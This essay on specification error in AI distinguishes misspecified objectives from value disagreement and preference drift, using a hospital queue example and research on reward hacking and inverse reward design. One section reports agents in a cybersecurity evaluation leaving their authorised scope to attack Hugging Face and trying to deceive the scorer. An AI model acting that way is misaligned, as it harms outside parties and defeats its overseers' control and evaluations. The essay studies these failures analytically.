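# Specification error and the need for a settled principal

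## What it means to call an objective wrong

In artificial intelligence, a *specification error* is a mismatch between the objective that developers give a system and what somebody wanted the system to achieve. Researchers call an objective with such an error *misspecified*. The usual example is King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and got his wish. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international statement of research needs, also uses this example. The Midas case is easy because it involves only one person's wishes, and he soon knows that he asked for the wrong thing. Most AI systems serve more than one person for years. If those people disagree about what the system is for, or if one of them comes to want something else, it may be hard to tell whether a bad result reflects a technical mistake, a dispute about values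 or a changed preference. Some therefore argue that nobody can call an objective misspecified without first settling whose wishes count, and as of when.

The *principal* is the person or body on whose behalf a system acts and whose wishes its objective ought to express, such as a single user, a company or a legislature. The *objective* is what the system is given to pursue, which may be a reward function (a rule that assigns numbers to outcomes, from which a system learns by trial and error), a score, a written instruction or a set of rules. The *target* is what the principal wants the system to achieve, and it is the standard for judging the objective. Because targets are hard to measure, developers often have the system optimise a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the target. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning*, a primer from a policy research centre at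 Georgetown University, gives the example of language models. Their developers want sensible replies to any prompt, but train the model to predict the next word of a text, which is a powerful but far from perfect substitute.

These terms distinguish the three diagnoses, at least in principle. A *specification error* is a mismatch between the objective and the target of a given principal at a given time. A *value disagreement* is a difference between the targets of two principals at the same time. A *preference drift* is a difference between the targets of one principal at two times. Only specification error involves the objective, so the other two would exist even if nobody had built the system. A principal is *settled* when people agree who it is and its target is definite and does not change over the period in question.

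### Correctness in ordinary software

Unlike a misspelling in a letter, an error in software depends on something outside the code. Software engineers have had longer than AI researchers to learn why.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* describes a computing system as a stack of six layers, of which four are enough for most purposes: intention, specification, program and execution. Suppose a phone owner wants to stop getting calls from call centres. That wish is the intention. The specification turns it into requirements: keep a list of call-centre numbers, renew it every few days, check each incoming call against it and block any match. The program puts the requirements into code, and the execution is what the phone physically does when it runs the code. The standard for each layer is the layer above it. The phone malfunctions if it does not do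 what the program instructs, the program is incorrect if it does not meet the specification, and the specification is incorrect if it does not express the intention. An intention can be incoherent, as when a client asks for two incompatible things, but it cannot depart from a higher layer because there is none.

"Correct" is therefore an incomplete word, like "taller", because it needs something to be measured against. Suppose the call centres change their numbers every morning. The phone rings all afternoon, even though it is executing the program properly and the program meets its specification exactly, and the owner is still right to complain. In 1950, Alan Turing distinguished errors of functioning, in which the machine fails to carry out its instructions, from errors of conclusion, in which it carries them out but does not do the job.

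What puts a specification above a program in the first place? Nothing in its wording, according to the philosopher Raymond Turner. Turner (2020), in *Computational Intention*, takes the definition of the greatest common divisor: a number z is the greatest common divisor of x and y if it divides both and is the biggest number that does. By itself this is a piece of mathematics and specifies nothing. It becomes a specification when somebody decides that a certain program P must conform to it, in the sense that

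∀x ∀y ∀z (P(x, y, z) → Gcd(x, y, z)),

or, in words, whenever P returns z for the inputs x and y, z is their greatest common divisor. Now imagine a person who finds the same program on a piece of paper, runs it on a few inputs and guesses that it computes greatest common divisors. The formula has not changed, but it now serves as a theory of the program. The difference shows when a run contradicts the formula. Someone who holds it as a specification keeps the formula and rewrites the program; someone who holds it as a theory keeps the program and gives up the formula. Turner's name for what the specification has and the theory lacks, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, is "correctness jurisdiction" over an artefact. The legal word is well chosen. A court has jurisdiction because somebody conferred it, and a second court may claim the same case.

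Turner also describes how developers arrive at a specification. They talk to clients and build a theory of what the clients want, revising it whenever it proves mistaken. Once the theory has reached some stability and agreement, they stop treating it as a guess and treat it as the standard for judging the product. He concedes that this is an idealisation and that developers may switch between the two attitudes throughout a project. Even so, his account relies on the stability and agreement that a settled principal would supply, and he does not explain what a specification's jurisdiction rests on when the clients never agree.

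Andreas Zeller, a computer scientist who works on debugging, finds the same dependence in practice. Zeller (2003), in *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs*, separates the cause of a failure from an error. A programmer can establish a cause by changing one thing, running the program again and seeing whether the failure goes away. An error is a deviation from what is correct, right or true, and that kind of experiment cannot reveal one. When a computer catches a virus from an e-mail, the virus code causes the infection, but it is not an error in the e-mail, since e-mails may legitimately contain anything. Without a formal specification, Zeller concludes, "there are no errors, only surprises", and programmers have to decide whether they like the surprise. Taken literally, this is too strong. The phone owner had a fair complaint without any formal document, because the blocking list did not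 do what was intended. But Zeller's argument does establish that without a precise standard no procedure can find the error, and people have to rely on interpretation. He adds a case in which interpretation turns into politics, and the location of the error depends on whom you ask. A function in somebody else's library does not meet its specification, the library's owners blame the way you use it, and you end up changing your own correct code.

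Jan Bergstra holds in *Four Conceptions of Instruction Sequence Faults* (2012) that a program cannot have a fault without a specification, and that people often forget to mention the specification. He distinguishes a program fault, where the program departs from its requirements, from a requirements fault, where the requirements depart from what people intended. A programmer who tries to fix a requirements fault by repairing the program is therefore changing the wrong thing.

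Bergstra's best example is the millennium bug. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year and so could not tell 2000 from 1900. Their designers had never meant them to last that long without major changes. But after decades of use, people expected the programs to keep working and judged them faulty by that standard, which Bergstra thinks is unfair to the designers. He also observes that if new requirements can emerge while a program is in use, a faultless program may become faulty with no change to its code. *About Instruction Sequence Testing* (2012) is stricter and judges a program only by requirements that were available before it was built. Both positions treat fault as relative to requirements, but they disagree about when those requirements must have been available, so whether the millennium programs were faulty depends on which position one accepts.

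A more recent case with the same structure involves machine learning. In January 2016, Google Translate began translating "Russia" as "Mordor" from Ukrainian into Russian, having picked up the usage from Ukrainians angry about the annexation of Crimea. Petricek (2017), in *Miscomputation in software*, imagines a class of pupils arguing over whether this was an error. One says it wasn't, because the system followed the specification of its learning algorithm. Others reply that the specification must have been to translate accurately, which the first pupil dismisses as a marketing slogan. The pupils agree on what the software did but disagree on which specification it should be judged against.

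### Where an AI objective sits

An AI objective belongs at the specification layer. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) distinguishes three kinds of objective that closely match the stack. The ideal objective, or "wishes", is the good behaviour the designers have in mind. The design objective, or "blueprint", is the one they use to build the system, and the revealed objective, or "behaviour", is the one that best describes what the system does. Training roughly takes the place of programming, so a gap between blueprint and behaviour resembles a program that fails its specification, while a gap between wishes and blueprint is a fault in the specification. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) also places misspecification between what the designer intended and what the designer implemented, though it counts the training environment and the learning algorithm as part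 of the specification too. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against automatically blaming the objective for a failure, since the fault may lie in the learning, the execution or some interaction of these.

A trained system is judged against its objective, but the objective itself can be correct or incorrect only relative to somebody's intention. Technical writers often acknowledge this in passing. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), for instance, describes an objective as misspecified "relative to the developer's implicitly intended goal". Much formal work drops this qualification and posits a *true reward function*, which researchers assume represents the target exactly. Kenton and his co-authors at DeepMind do ask whose target it should be, and list an individual, a group, a company, a country and all of humanity as candidates.

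Even with one person in charge, it is hard to check whether a specification matches what that person wants. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one user wants 1, 2, 3, 4, with one copy of each number kept, while another wants 1, 3, 4, with every repeated number removed. The same program is right for one user and wrong for the other, so reading the code alone can't show whether it is correct. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) defines a formula as a correct rendering of a request when it admits all the behaviour the user intends and nothing else, and states that no machine can check this automatically because only the user knows what they intend. In a small study that Lahiri reports, 15 professional developers approved or rejected sample outputs chosen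 to expose ambiguities, and the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. This is encouraging, but the method depends on the user having an answer to give.

Often there are several people to ask. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, considers the step from what people require to a machine's specification especially difficult, partly because those affected by a project may not see the same problem. She retells a case of malnutrition in Cali, Colombia, where everybody agreed that the matter was urgent. Nutritionists looked for a better diet, agronomists for more protein per field, public health specialists for clean water, and economists for higher incomes. If each group had commissioned a planning program, the specifications would all have differed, and each program would have been defective by the other groups' standards.

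### A hospital queue

In an invented example, a hospital uses a program to order its waiting list. Each patient has a score out of ten for urgency and another for time already spent waiting. The program ranks patients by the weighted sum w × urgency + (1 − w) × waiting, where w is the weight given to urgency. Patient A is seriously ill and has just arrived, with scores of 8 for urgency and 1 for waiting. Patient B is less ill but has waited a long time, with scores of 5 for urgency and 9 for waiting.

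The head doctor wants urgency to count for 0.8 and waiting for 0.2, which puts A first. She tells a programmer, who types the two numbers into the formula in the wrong order, and B appears at the top of the list. The sorting routine works perfectly. It sorts by the formula it has, and the formula is wrong. (Had the doctor signed a memo with the right numbers, Bergstra would presumably call the swap a program fault, since the memo would then be the specification. The formula is the system's objective in either case, and in either case it does not match her target.)

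The hospital's administrator worries about long waits and wants weights of 0.4 and 0.6, which put B first. A year later the doctor has moved partway towards the administrator's view and favours equal weights, which also put B first.

| Weights | Urgency / waiting | Patient A | Patient B | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's target today | 0.8 / 0.2 | 6.6 | 5.8 | A |
| Formula as typed | 0.2 / 0.8 | 2.4 | 8.2 | B |
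| Administrator's target today | 0.4 / 0.6 | 3.8 | 7.4 | B |
| Doctor's target a year later | 0.5 / 0.5 | 4.5 | 7.0 | B |

A comes first only if urgency weighs more than 8/11, or about 0.73, and of the four sets of weights, only the doctor's current ones exceed that. The output "B before A" is therefore an error for the doctor today, but correct for the administrator today and for the doctor next year. The gap between the doctor's target and the formula is a specification error, the gap between the doctor and the administrator is a value disagreement, and the gap between the doctor and her later self is a preference drift. Restoring the weights to the order the doctor gave moves A to the top, so an experiment like Zeller's can establish what caused the list's order, but not whether the list was wrong.

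Agreement on this one pair does not mean that the administrator has the formula he wants. If one patient scores 9 for urgency and 3 for waiting, and another scores 4 and 5, his weights favour the more urgent patient by 5.4 to 4.6, but the formula as typed favours the other by 4.8 to 4.2. Strictly, the formula is misspecified for him as well, although he will not notice until such a pair turns up. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the general point that a numerical difference between what people want and what they specified is not by itself a defect with consequences.

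Each of these verdicts is clear as long as we specify whose target it refers to and at what time. But suppose the hospital has never decided whether the doctor or the administrator has the final say over the list, or whether the program should follow last year's wishes or this year's. A relative of patient A asks whether the computer made a mistake. Perhaps the answer only needs to specify for whom and when, and the three categories remain distinct. Or perhaps, because there is no fact about whose target counts, there is also no fact about which category the failure belongs to, and the distinction between the categories breaks down.

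## The view that error is a gap from a true objective

Most technical work on misspecification would answer patient A's relative by assuming that a true reward function fixes the right order for the list, and that any harmful departure from it is an error. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for example, represents the designer's preferences over outcomes as a true reward function, r*, which is too complex for anyone to write down exactly, so the agent optimises a proxy. Only the agent is uncertain about r*, since the designer has definite preferences throughout.

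The attraction of this view is that it turns error into a quantity. A policy is a rule that tells an agent what to do in each situation. Let J*(π) be the average true reward that a policy π earns, π* the best policy by the true reward and π̂ the best policy by the proxy. The loss from using the proxy is then

loss = J*(π*) − J*(π̂).

It is never negative, and it is zero when the proxy leads to behaviour as good as the best available. Suppose the doctor's present weights are the true reward in the hospital example. Putting A first earns 6.6 and putting B first earns 5.8, so the swapped weights lose 0.8 points on this pair. An engineer can compute that figure without asking what the administrator thinks, and can compare two faulty formulas and repair the worse one first. Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 are inexact, but they lose nothing on this pair because they still put A first.

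### The boat race

The standard example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei about an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The goal, "as understood by most humans", is to finish the race quickly and preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

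DeepMind (2020) attributes the failure to reward shaping, in which designers add small rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn. These extra rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", which roughly means that each position has a fixed value and the extra reward for a move is the difference in value between the two positions. Under such a scheme, a boat that returns to its starting point gains nothing overall, whereas the CoastRunners targets rewarded the boat on every lap.

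The view is sufficient here because it identifies the fault, explains the behaviour and suggests a repair. The phrase "most humans" does allow for a player who only wants points and thinks the agent is brilliant. But OpenAI had put the game into a benchmark for racing, so the score was the wrong objective by OpenAI's own target.

### Nine faulty rewards

A failure in a single game could be a fluke. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) looked for the same kind of failure systematically in four simulated environments. They chose a true reward for each environment and constructed nine proxies of three types. In *misweighting*, the proxy includes the same considerations as the true reward but weights them differently, as in the hospital's swapped formula. In an *ontological* misspecification, the proxy captures the same concept through a different quantity,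 such as average speed instead of commuting time to measure congestion. In a *scope* misspecification, the proxy covers too small an area or period, as when a city monitors speeds only on its highways and pushes congestion into local streets.

| Environment | Proxy | Type | True reward fell? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
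| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed in place of commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID response | Penalises health costs too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| COVID response | Leaves out political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Atari game | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
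| Atari game | Adds a penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk in place of cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

Pan and colleagues trained each agent on the proxy and then scored its behaviour by the true reward. They repeated this with neural networks whose parameter counts varied by two to four orders of magnitude. In some tests they varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of its observations. More capable agents tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell abruptly once the agent passed some threshold of capability. Pan and colleagues call such an abrupt change a phase transition.

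One of these cases involved cars joining a highway from a ramp. The true reward favoured short commutes, while the proxy favoured high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, but larger ones stopped their car on the ramp so that the cars on the highway, which were far more numerous, never had to slow down for it. This raised average speed, but it also raised average commuting time because the passengers on the ramp were stuck. This was the only case tested in which proxy and true reward were negatively correlated. In the others the correlation was positive, often strongly so, but true reward could still fall, so a developer who checked only the correlation might have been reassured. These were small agents in simulations, so we can't infer from the experiment how often current systems fail in this way. But it shows that a proxy that works for a weak agent may fail for a stronger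 one, even if the objective stays the same.

All these measurements depend on a true reward that the experimenters stipulated. Few people would object to their choice for the highway ramp, but the COVID case is more debatable. In that case, the agent set social distancing levels for a simulated population modelled on Austin, Texas. The proxy counted public health and the economy, while the true reward also counted political cost. The larger network imposed restrictions early and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It did badly on the true reward because strict rules without visible signs of infection might provoke unrest. A health department told to ignore politics would have called the same policy a success.

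In the glucose simulation, an agent gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes. The proxy was the patient's health risk, and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment, which Pan and colleagues justify from the perspective of a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin, and treatment cost more overall at $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin. One visit costs as much as about 4,200 units, so the larger networks must have used more than that many extra units for each visit they prevented. But if the true reward reflected the wishes of a patient who wants the least risk and can afford the insulin, there would be nothing wrong with the proxy, and the larger networks would be better.

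The experiment is still valid, because anyone studying what happens when proxy and target differ has to fix both. But its design assumes a settled principal, so it cannot show that we could do without one. Pan and colleagues note that in traffic control or a pandemic the true reward may be observable only sporadically or not at all. They also tried to detect bad policies without the true reward, by comparing each policy with a smaller one that people had approved. Every detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

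### A relation between two functions

Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, put the idea of a harmful gap into a general form. Two reward functions are *hackable* with respect to each other, over a given set of policies, if some change of policy raises the average reward by one function and lowers it by the other. In symbols, there are policies π and π′ such that

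J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If no such pair of policies exists, the functions are *unhackable*, and optimising one can never reduce the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose their actions at random), two reward functions that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, rating every policy the same. Useful unhackable pairs exist for deterministic policies and for finite sets of stochastic ones. The result is strong support for defenders of the standard view because it explains why a system with enough freedom of action can exploit almost any imperfect proxy.

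The definition is symmetrical, though, so it doesn't mark one function as the target and the other as the proxy. The doctor's weights and the administrator's weights are hackable with respect to each other, since moving A to the top of the list raises the score under her weights and lowers it under his, but neither set is a mistaken version of the other. A reward function, like Turner's formula for the greatest common divisor, becomes the standard for judging another only when somebody gives it that role.

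### Inferring a hidden target

A defender can concede that nobody can write down the true reward and still maintain that it exists. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) builds a method on this idea. The system treats the reward function it receives as evidence of what the designer wants, rather than as the definition of it. In the paper's example, an engineer called Alice wants a robot to reach a target over dirt paths and grass. She rewards speed and penalises grass. She does not think to mention lava, because there is none where she trains the robot. A robot that takes her reward function literally may drive into lava when it encounters some elsewhere.

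The method assumes that designers tend to pick proxies that lead to good behaviour, by the true reward, in the training environment. Let w* be the weights in the true reward, w̃ the weights in Alice's proxy and M̃ the training environment. Then

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̃),

where φ̃ summarises the behaviour that the proxy produces in training (how much grass the robot crosses, for instance) and β represents how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule reverses the direction of inference:

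P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w*, M̃) P(w*).

The last term is the prior, the probability the system gives to each possible true reward before it sees Alice's proxy. On a map without lava, a true reward that forbids lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour, so Alice's proxy is equally good evidence for both. The system therefore remains uncertain about lava, and a cautious planner avoids it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot avoided the lava in a simulated grid called Lavaland, even when the designer had built no indicator for lava.

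Suppose a short cut through lava gains the robot two points, and that crossing lava loses it ten points if Alice minds and none if she doesn't. The training map gives no evidence about which is true, so the system has to rely on its prior. If its prior probability that Alice minds is one half, the expected loss is five points and the robot goes round. If the probability is one in twenty, the expected loss is half a point, and a robot that maximizes its expected score drives through. A planner that always prepares for the worst would still avoid the lava, but it might also take long detours around harmless puddles.

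Alice's target and her proxy are the same in both cases, but the error is now in the prior, which somebody also had to choose. The error can also be in β. In the approximate version of their method, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain, β acts like the number of demonstrations the robot is assumed to have received from Alice. If she is careless and β is high, the robot will treat her mistakes as what she wants.

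Follow-up work states the assumptions openly. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes nothing about the set of possible true rewards except that the system has a prior over them and can approximately update it. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate proxy for each of several environments, and the system combines them to estimate one fixed set of true parameters, which the designer knows "implicitly". The paper assumes that each proxy depends only on those parameters and the environment she wrote it for. If the doctor set the weights for one ward and the administrator set them for another, a system built on this assumption would treat their urgency weights of 0.8 and 0.4 as two imperfect readings of a single number. It might settle near 0.6, which is neither person's target. The same could happen if one designer changed her mind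 between wards. It is also doubtful whether anybody has a single true reward function over a period of years.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) introduced *assistance games*, which have an advantage over ordinary reward design because nobody has to write down the reward. A human and a machine act in a shared environment, and both are rewarded according to the human's reward function, which only the human knows. The machine learns about it from what the human does and acts on its current estimate. It still needs a prior over possible reward functions and a model of how a person with a given reward function behaves. If that model is wrong, the machine may become confident of the wrong reward function even when it is observing the right person.

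### Behaviour that fits many targets

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argue in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018) that the machine can't also learn the model of the person from observation. What people do depends on both what they want and how rationally they pursue it, and many combinations of the two produce the same behaviour.

Suppose the doctor faces many pairs of patients just like A and B, and puts the more urgent one first 88% of the time. A common model gives the probability of this choice as

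P(A first) = 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)),

where d is how much more she values putting A first and β is how reliably she acts on what she values. Only the product βd affects the prediction, and a figure of 88% requires a product of about 2. She may have d = 2 and β = 1, in which case she wants A first and slips now and then. But d = −2 and β = −1 fit equally well, and they describe a doctor who wants B first and systematically does the opposite of what she wants. A third possibility is that she has no preference at all and puts A first 88% of the time out of habit. Watching her for another year would not help, since all three predict exactly the same choices.

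Nobody believes in the perverse doctor, but simplicity alone does not rule her out. Armstrong and Mindermann show that some absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one, and in this example the perverse doctor differs from the sensible one by two minus signs. We rule her out by assuming something about how people's choices relate to their wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and hold that we cannot get them from observation alone.

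Despite this argument, there may still be a true reward. The doctor may want something definite that nobody can infer from her conduct. Her colleagues could ask her, but her answer is also behaviour, and they would have to assume that she is sincere and knows what she wants. The argument is a stronger objection to the hope that a system could discover the target by observation, so that people would not have to settle it. Whoever chooses the model of the doctor's mistakes has, in effect, already decided which of her choices are mistakes and which reveal what she wants. Some defenders define the target as what she would want after ideal reflection, but her present choices are even weaker evidence of that.

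### A case with no correct reward

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) say in *Expectation Alignment* that earlier work never clearly defined a misspecified objective, and they offer a definition based on what the user expects. An expectation is a limit on how often the agent should be in certain states, for example "never in the unsafe state". A user regards a reward function as sufficient if, given their beliefs about the agent and its environment, every policy they think the agent might adopt would meet all their expectations. That reward function is misspecified if at least one of its optimal policies in the actual environment breaks at least one expectation.

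Their main example has two switches. One takes the agent to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and the user has mixed them up. No reward function both satisfies the user and gets the agent to the safe state, because the user thinks the switch that leads there would lead to disaster and accepts only reward functions that make the agent press the other one. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that we cannot speak of a single true reward function here, and that this rules out methods such as inverse reward design, which look for a reward function that fits both the intended and the actual environment.

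The example is less decisive than it seems, because it depends on what rewards can attach to. In Mechergui and Sreedharan's model, rewards attach to a state together with the action the agent takes there. The agent cannot act once it reaches an end state, so the user can reward only the pressing of a switch. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* attaches rewards to outcomes. If the user could reward the safe outcome directly, the same reward function would be right whether the switches worked as the user believes or as they actually do. The mix-up would then be a mistake about the world that does not change the target.

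Mechergui and Sreedharan also keep a fixed target. They replace the true reward function with the user's expectations, which they say carry over directly from one environment to the other. Their definition lets a developer apply it without assuming that anyone has a complete numerical ranking of outcomes in mind, but it still requires one user with definite expectations.

### The attack on Hugging Face

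The best recent evidence for the standard view is a failure in a cybersecurity evaluation that OpenAI ran in July 2026. AI agents had to break into designated test software, and they were supposed to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Most of those that joined the attack seem to have been looking for information about how the evaluation would score them.

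METR examined whether the agents recognised that nobody had asked for this. It found that they often described their own or other agents' actions as unintended, and that none concluded the attack was part of the task. One agent noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another wrote that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope", then continued on the grounds that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

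The scoring itself had a gap like the one in CoastRunners. Agents were supposed to succeed by exploiting a particular weakness, but as METR understands it, the scorer did not check how an agent got its answer and would have accepted a correct answer reached another way. The agents wrongly believed that it did check, and this belief drove much of their effort to learn about the scorer and deceive it.

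Großmann (2026), a critic of the whole idea of alignment, quotes the same agent in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* and argues that almost any harm can later be called "unintended" unless people fix the relevant intention independently of the outcome. This incident meets that condition, because the limit was clear enough for agents to write it down while they were crossing it.

The evidence has weaknesses. METR based this finding on only 10 to 30 transcripts and, to analyse them, relied heavily on AI systems that it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI also limited how much of the agents' reasoning METR could quote. And an agent's remark is evidence of how it interpreted the task, which may differ from what OpenAI wanted. But it is hard to think of a plausible reading on which OpenAI wanted its agents to attack another company, so on this point there was a definite objective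 and the agents departed from it.

It is less clear that the objective was to blame. Inverse reward design and assistance games are remedies for a system that is uncertain about what its principal wants, but at least some of these agents had correctly worked out what their principal wanted and carried on anyway. Their training may have rewarded passing a test more than staying within its limits, which would be a specification error. The training objective could also have been sound, and the agents learned something else from it. Their remarks about scope fit either explanation.

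## The argument from contested targets

OpenAI designed that evaluation and set its limits, and nobody else had a rival claim to say what the agents were for. The hospital is a harder case, because the doctor and the administrator can both claim that the waiting list is theirs to order. Suppose the programmer had typed in the administrator's weights, so that the formula matches his target exactly and departs from hers. A critic of the standard view could then argue as follows:

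1. An objective is misspecified if and only if it departs from the principal's target.
2. The doctor and the administrator each have a claim to be the principal, and their targets differ.
3. Nothing makes one claim better than the other.
4. So there is no such thing as *the* principal's target.
5. So the statement "the formula is misspecified", made without naming anyone, has nothing to be true of.

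Premise 1 only defines the word, and premise 2 describes the hospital. Premise 3 is easy to overlook, but the argument depends on it, because without it one of the two claims might be mistaken.

The conclusion has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, the statement that the formula is misspecified is incomplete, as "taller" is, and becomes true or false once somebody names a principal. In the strong form, there is no fact about whether the formula is misspecified, and so no fact about whether patient A's relative is complaining about a technical mistake or has entered a dispute about values. Someone who accepts only the weak form can tell the relative that the list is wrong by the doctor's target and right by the administrator's. In the strong form, this doesn't answer her question, because she asked about the hospital's list and the hospital has no target.

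### Aligned to what?

Großmann argues that *alignment*, the goal of making AI systems act according to human values, is not well defined, because it assumes a stable and identifiable set of values. He divides the difficulty into a *normative* problem of deciding what the target should be, an *epistemic* problem of finding out what people want and what an action will lead to, and a *dynamic* problem that arises when the target changes.

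The epistemic problem does not support the argument from contested targets, because anyone who has this problem assumes that there is something to find out. In one of Großmann's examples, an AI system helps a drug company optimise a protein interaction, and it later turns out that a new pathogen relies on a similar one. The people involved lacked a fact about the world, but they did not disagree about what is desirable.

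Großmann's example of debiasing fits the normative problem better. Researchers trying to remove gender stereotypes from a program's representation of words broke the association between "receptionist" and "female" but kept the one between "queen" and "female". Somebody has to judge which associations are harmful and which are part of a word's meaning, and people who judge differently will have different targets for the same program. Großmann accepts that narrow targets can be explicit, such as a rule that an agent may take only approved actions. He objects to broad targets, and his objection would not cover OpenAI's cybersecurity test.

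Alignment is a relation, so a claim that a system is aligned must specify what it is aligned to. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, find that researchers use the word for at least three ideals: doing reliably what developers intend, avoiding harm to society, and not taking control away from people. A recommender system that maximises clicks may do what its designers wish and still be misaligned by a social standard such as truthfulness. Jha and colleagues think the shared word makes normative disagreements look technical. For instance, training a model to make fewer false statements looks like an improvement to people worried about misinformation, but people worried about a takeover may object that it makes the model more competent.

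In *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) measure misalignment only for a given population and a given *problem area*, such as immigration policy or grocery shopping. They consider the claim that Facebook's AI is misaligned with humanity, and ask, "with whom are they aligned, and on what?" Russian operatives who spread propaganda on the site may find that it serves them very well, as may shareholders who want the company's value to rise. In the United States, people on the right might call it misaligned because it subverts free speech, and people on the left because it amplifies disinformation.

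Their measure is the probability that two members of the population, picked at random, have incompatible goals. If the goals exclude one another and nᵢ of the N members hold goal i, then

P(misaligned) = Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ nᵢnⱼ / N².

In a hospital with 100 staff, of whom 60 side with the doctor and 40 with the administrator, the measure comes to 2 × 60 × 40 / 100² = 0.48. The population may include AI systems, so we can add the program as member 101. The figure is then 0.478 if the program's formula matches the majority's target and 0.482 if it matches the minority's. The measure therefore depends almost entirely on how divided the hospital is, and what the program does barely changes it. The model also permits us to shrink the population to the program and the doctor, but then we have already chosen the doctor as principal.

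In one of their case studies, a shop's recommender system maximises the amount a customer spends at checkout. It works well for a parent who wants to buy groceries quickly. Late one night after a holiday, its recommendations lead the same parent to buy a heap of clearance decorations, which she regrets and sends back at the shop's expense. Kierans and colleagues take this to show that an AI system has no single state of alignment. But the shop wanted profit after returns and gave the system sales before returns, so by the shop's own target this is a specification error, much like the boat race. The conflict between the customer's wish not to waste money and the shop's wish to clear its stock is a value disagreement. The example therefore supports the weak conclusion and counts somewhat against the strong one, because each verdict is clear once we name the party whose target we are using.

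Kierans and colleagues admit that their measure of misalignment lacks a rigorous definition of a problem area and that they pick problem areas by intuition. In a driving example, a car and a pedestrian score 0.70 for misalignment even though they share the goal of avoiding a collision and, by the model's definition, identical goals do not conflict. The calculation produces this score because it leaves out the term for conflict.

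### Ignorance, indeterminacy and heaps of sand

Whether there is any fact of the matter about a contested target is partly a question about vagueness. Philosophers usually introduce vagueness by asking when a heap of sand stops being a heap if you remove one grain at a time. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) take three accounts of vagueness from the philosopher Ruth Chang and find each of them in AI research. The last column of the table applies these accounts to the hospital.

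| Account | The heap | Is the formula misspecified? |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | An exact number of grains makes a heap, even if nobody knows it | Yes or no, and more information might tell us |
| Ontic incomparabilism | Nothing in the world favours one cut-off over the next | No answer, however much we learn |
| Semantic indeterminism | Each community draws the line by its own rules | An answer only relative to a community |

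An epistemicist rejects the argument from contested targets altogether. Ontic incomparabilism leads to the argument's strong conclusion, and semantic indeterminism leads to its weak one. Dobbe and colleagues associate epistemicism with the research programme of inferring people's preferences from their behaviour, which treats the target as an unknown quantity. They call this situation *normative uncertainty* and contrast it with *normative indeterminacy*, in which no prior standard or consensus exists for the system to learn. They argue that none of the three accounts is enough by itself, and that developers have to deliberate with the people affected and leave room for dissent.

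Vagueness is probably the wrong model for the hospital. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes a vague word, which has one meaning with unclear boundaries, such as "tall", from an ambiguous word, which has several distinct meanings, such as "harmful" when it could mean harmful to bodies, feelings or reputations. "The target of the waiting list" looks ambiguous, because it could refer to the doctor's weights or the administrator's, and both are exact. The usual remedy for ambiguity is to ask which meaning the speaker has in mind, which again supports the weak conclusion. It is vague, however, who has a stake in the list. Patients surely do, and perhaps their relatives, but it is hard to say where the line falls.

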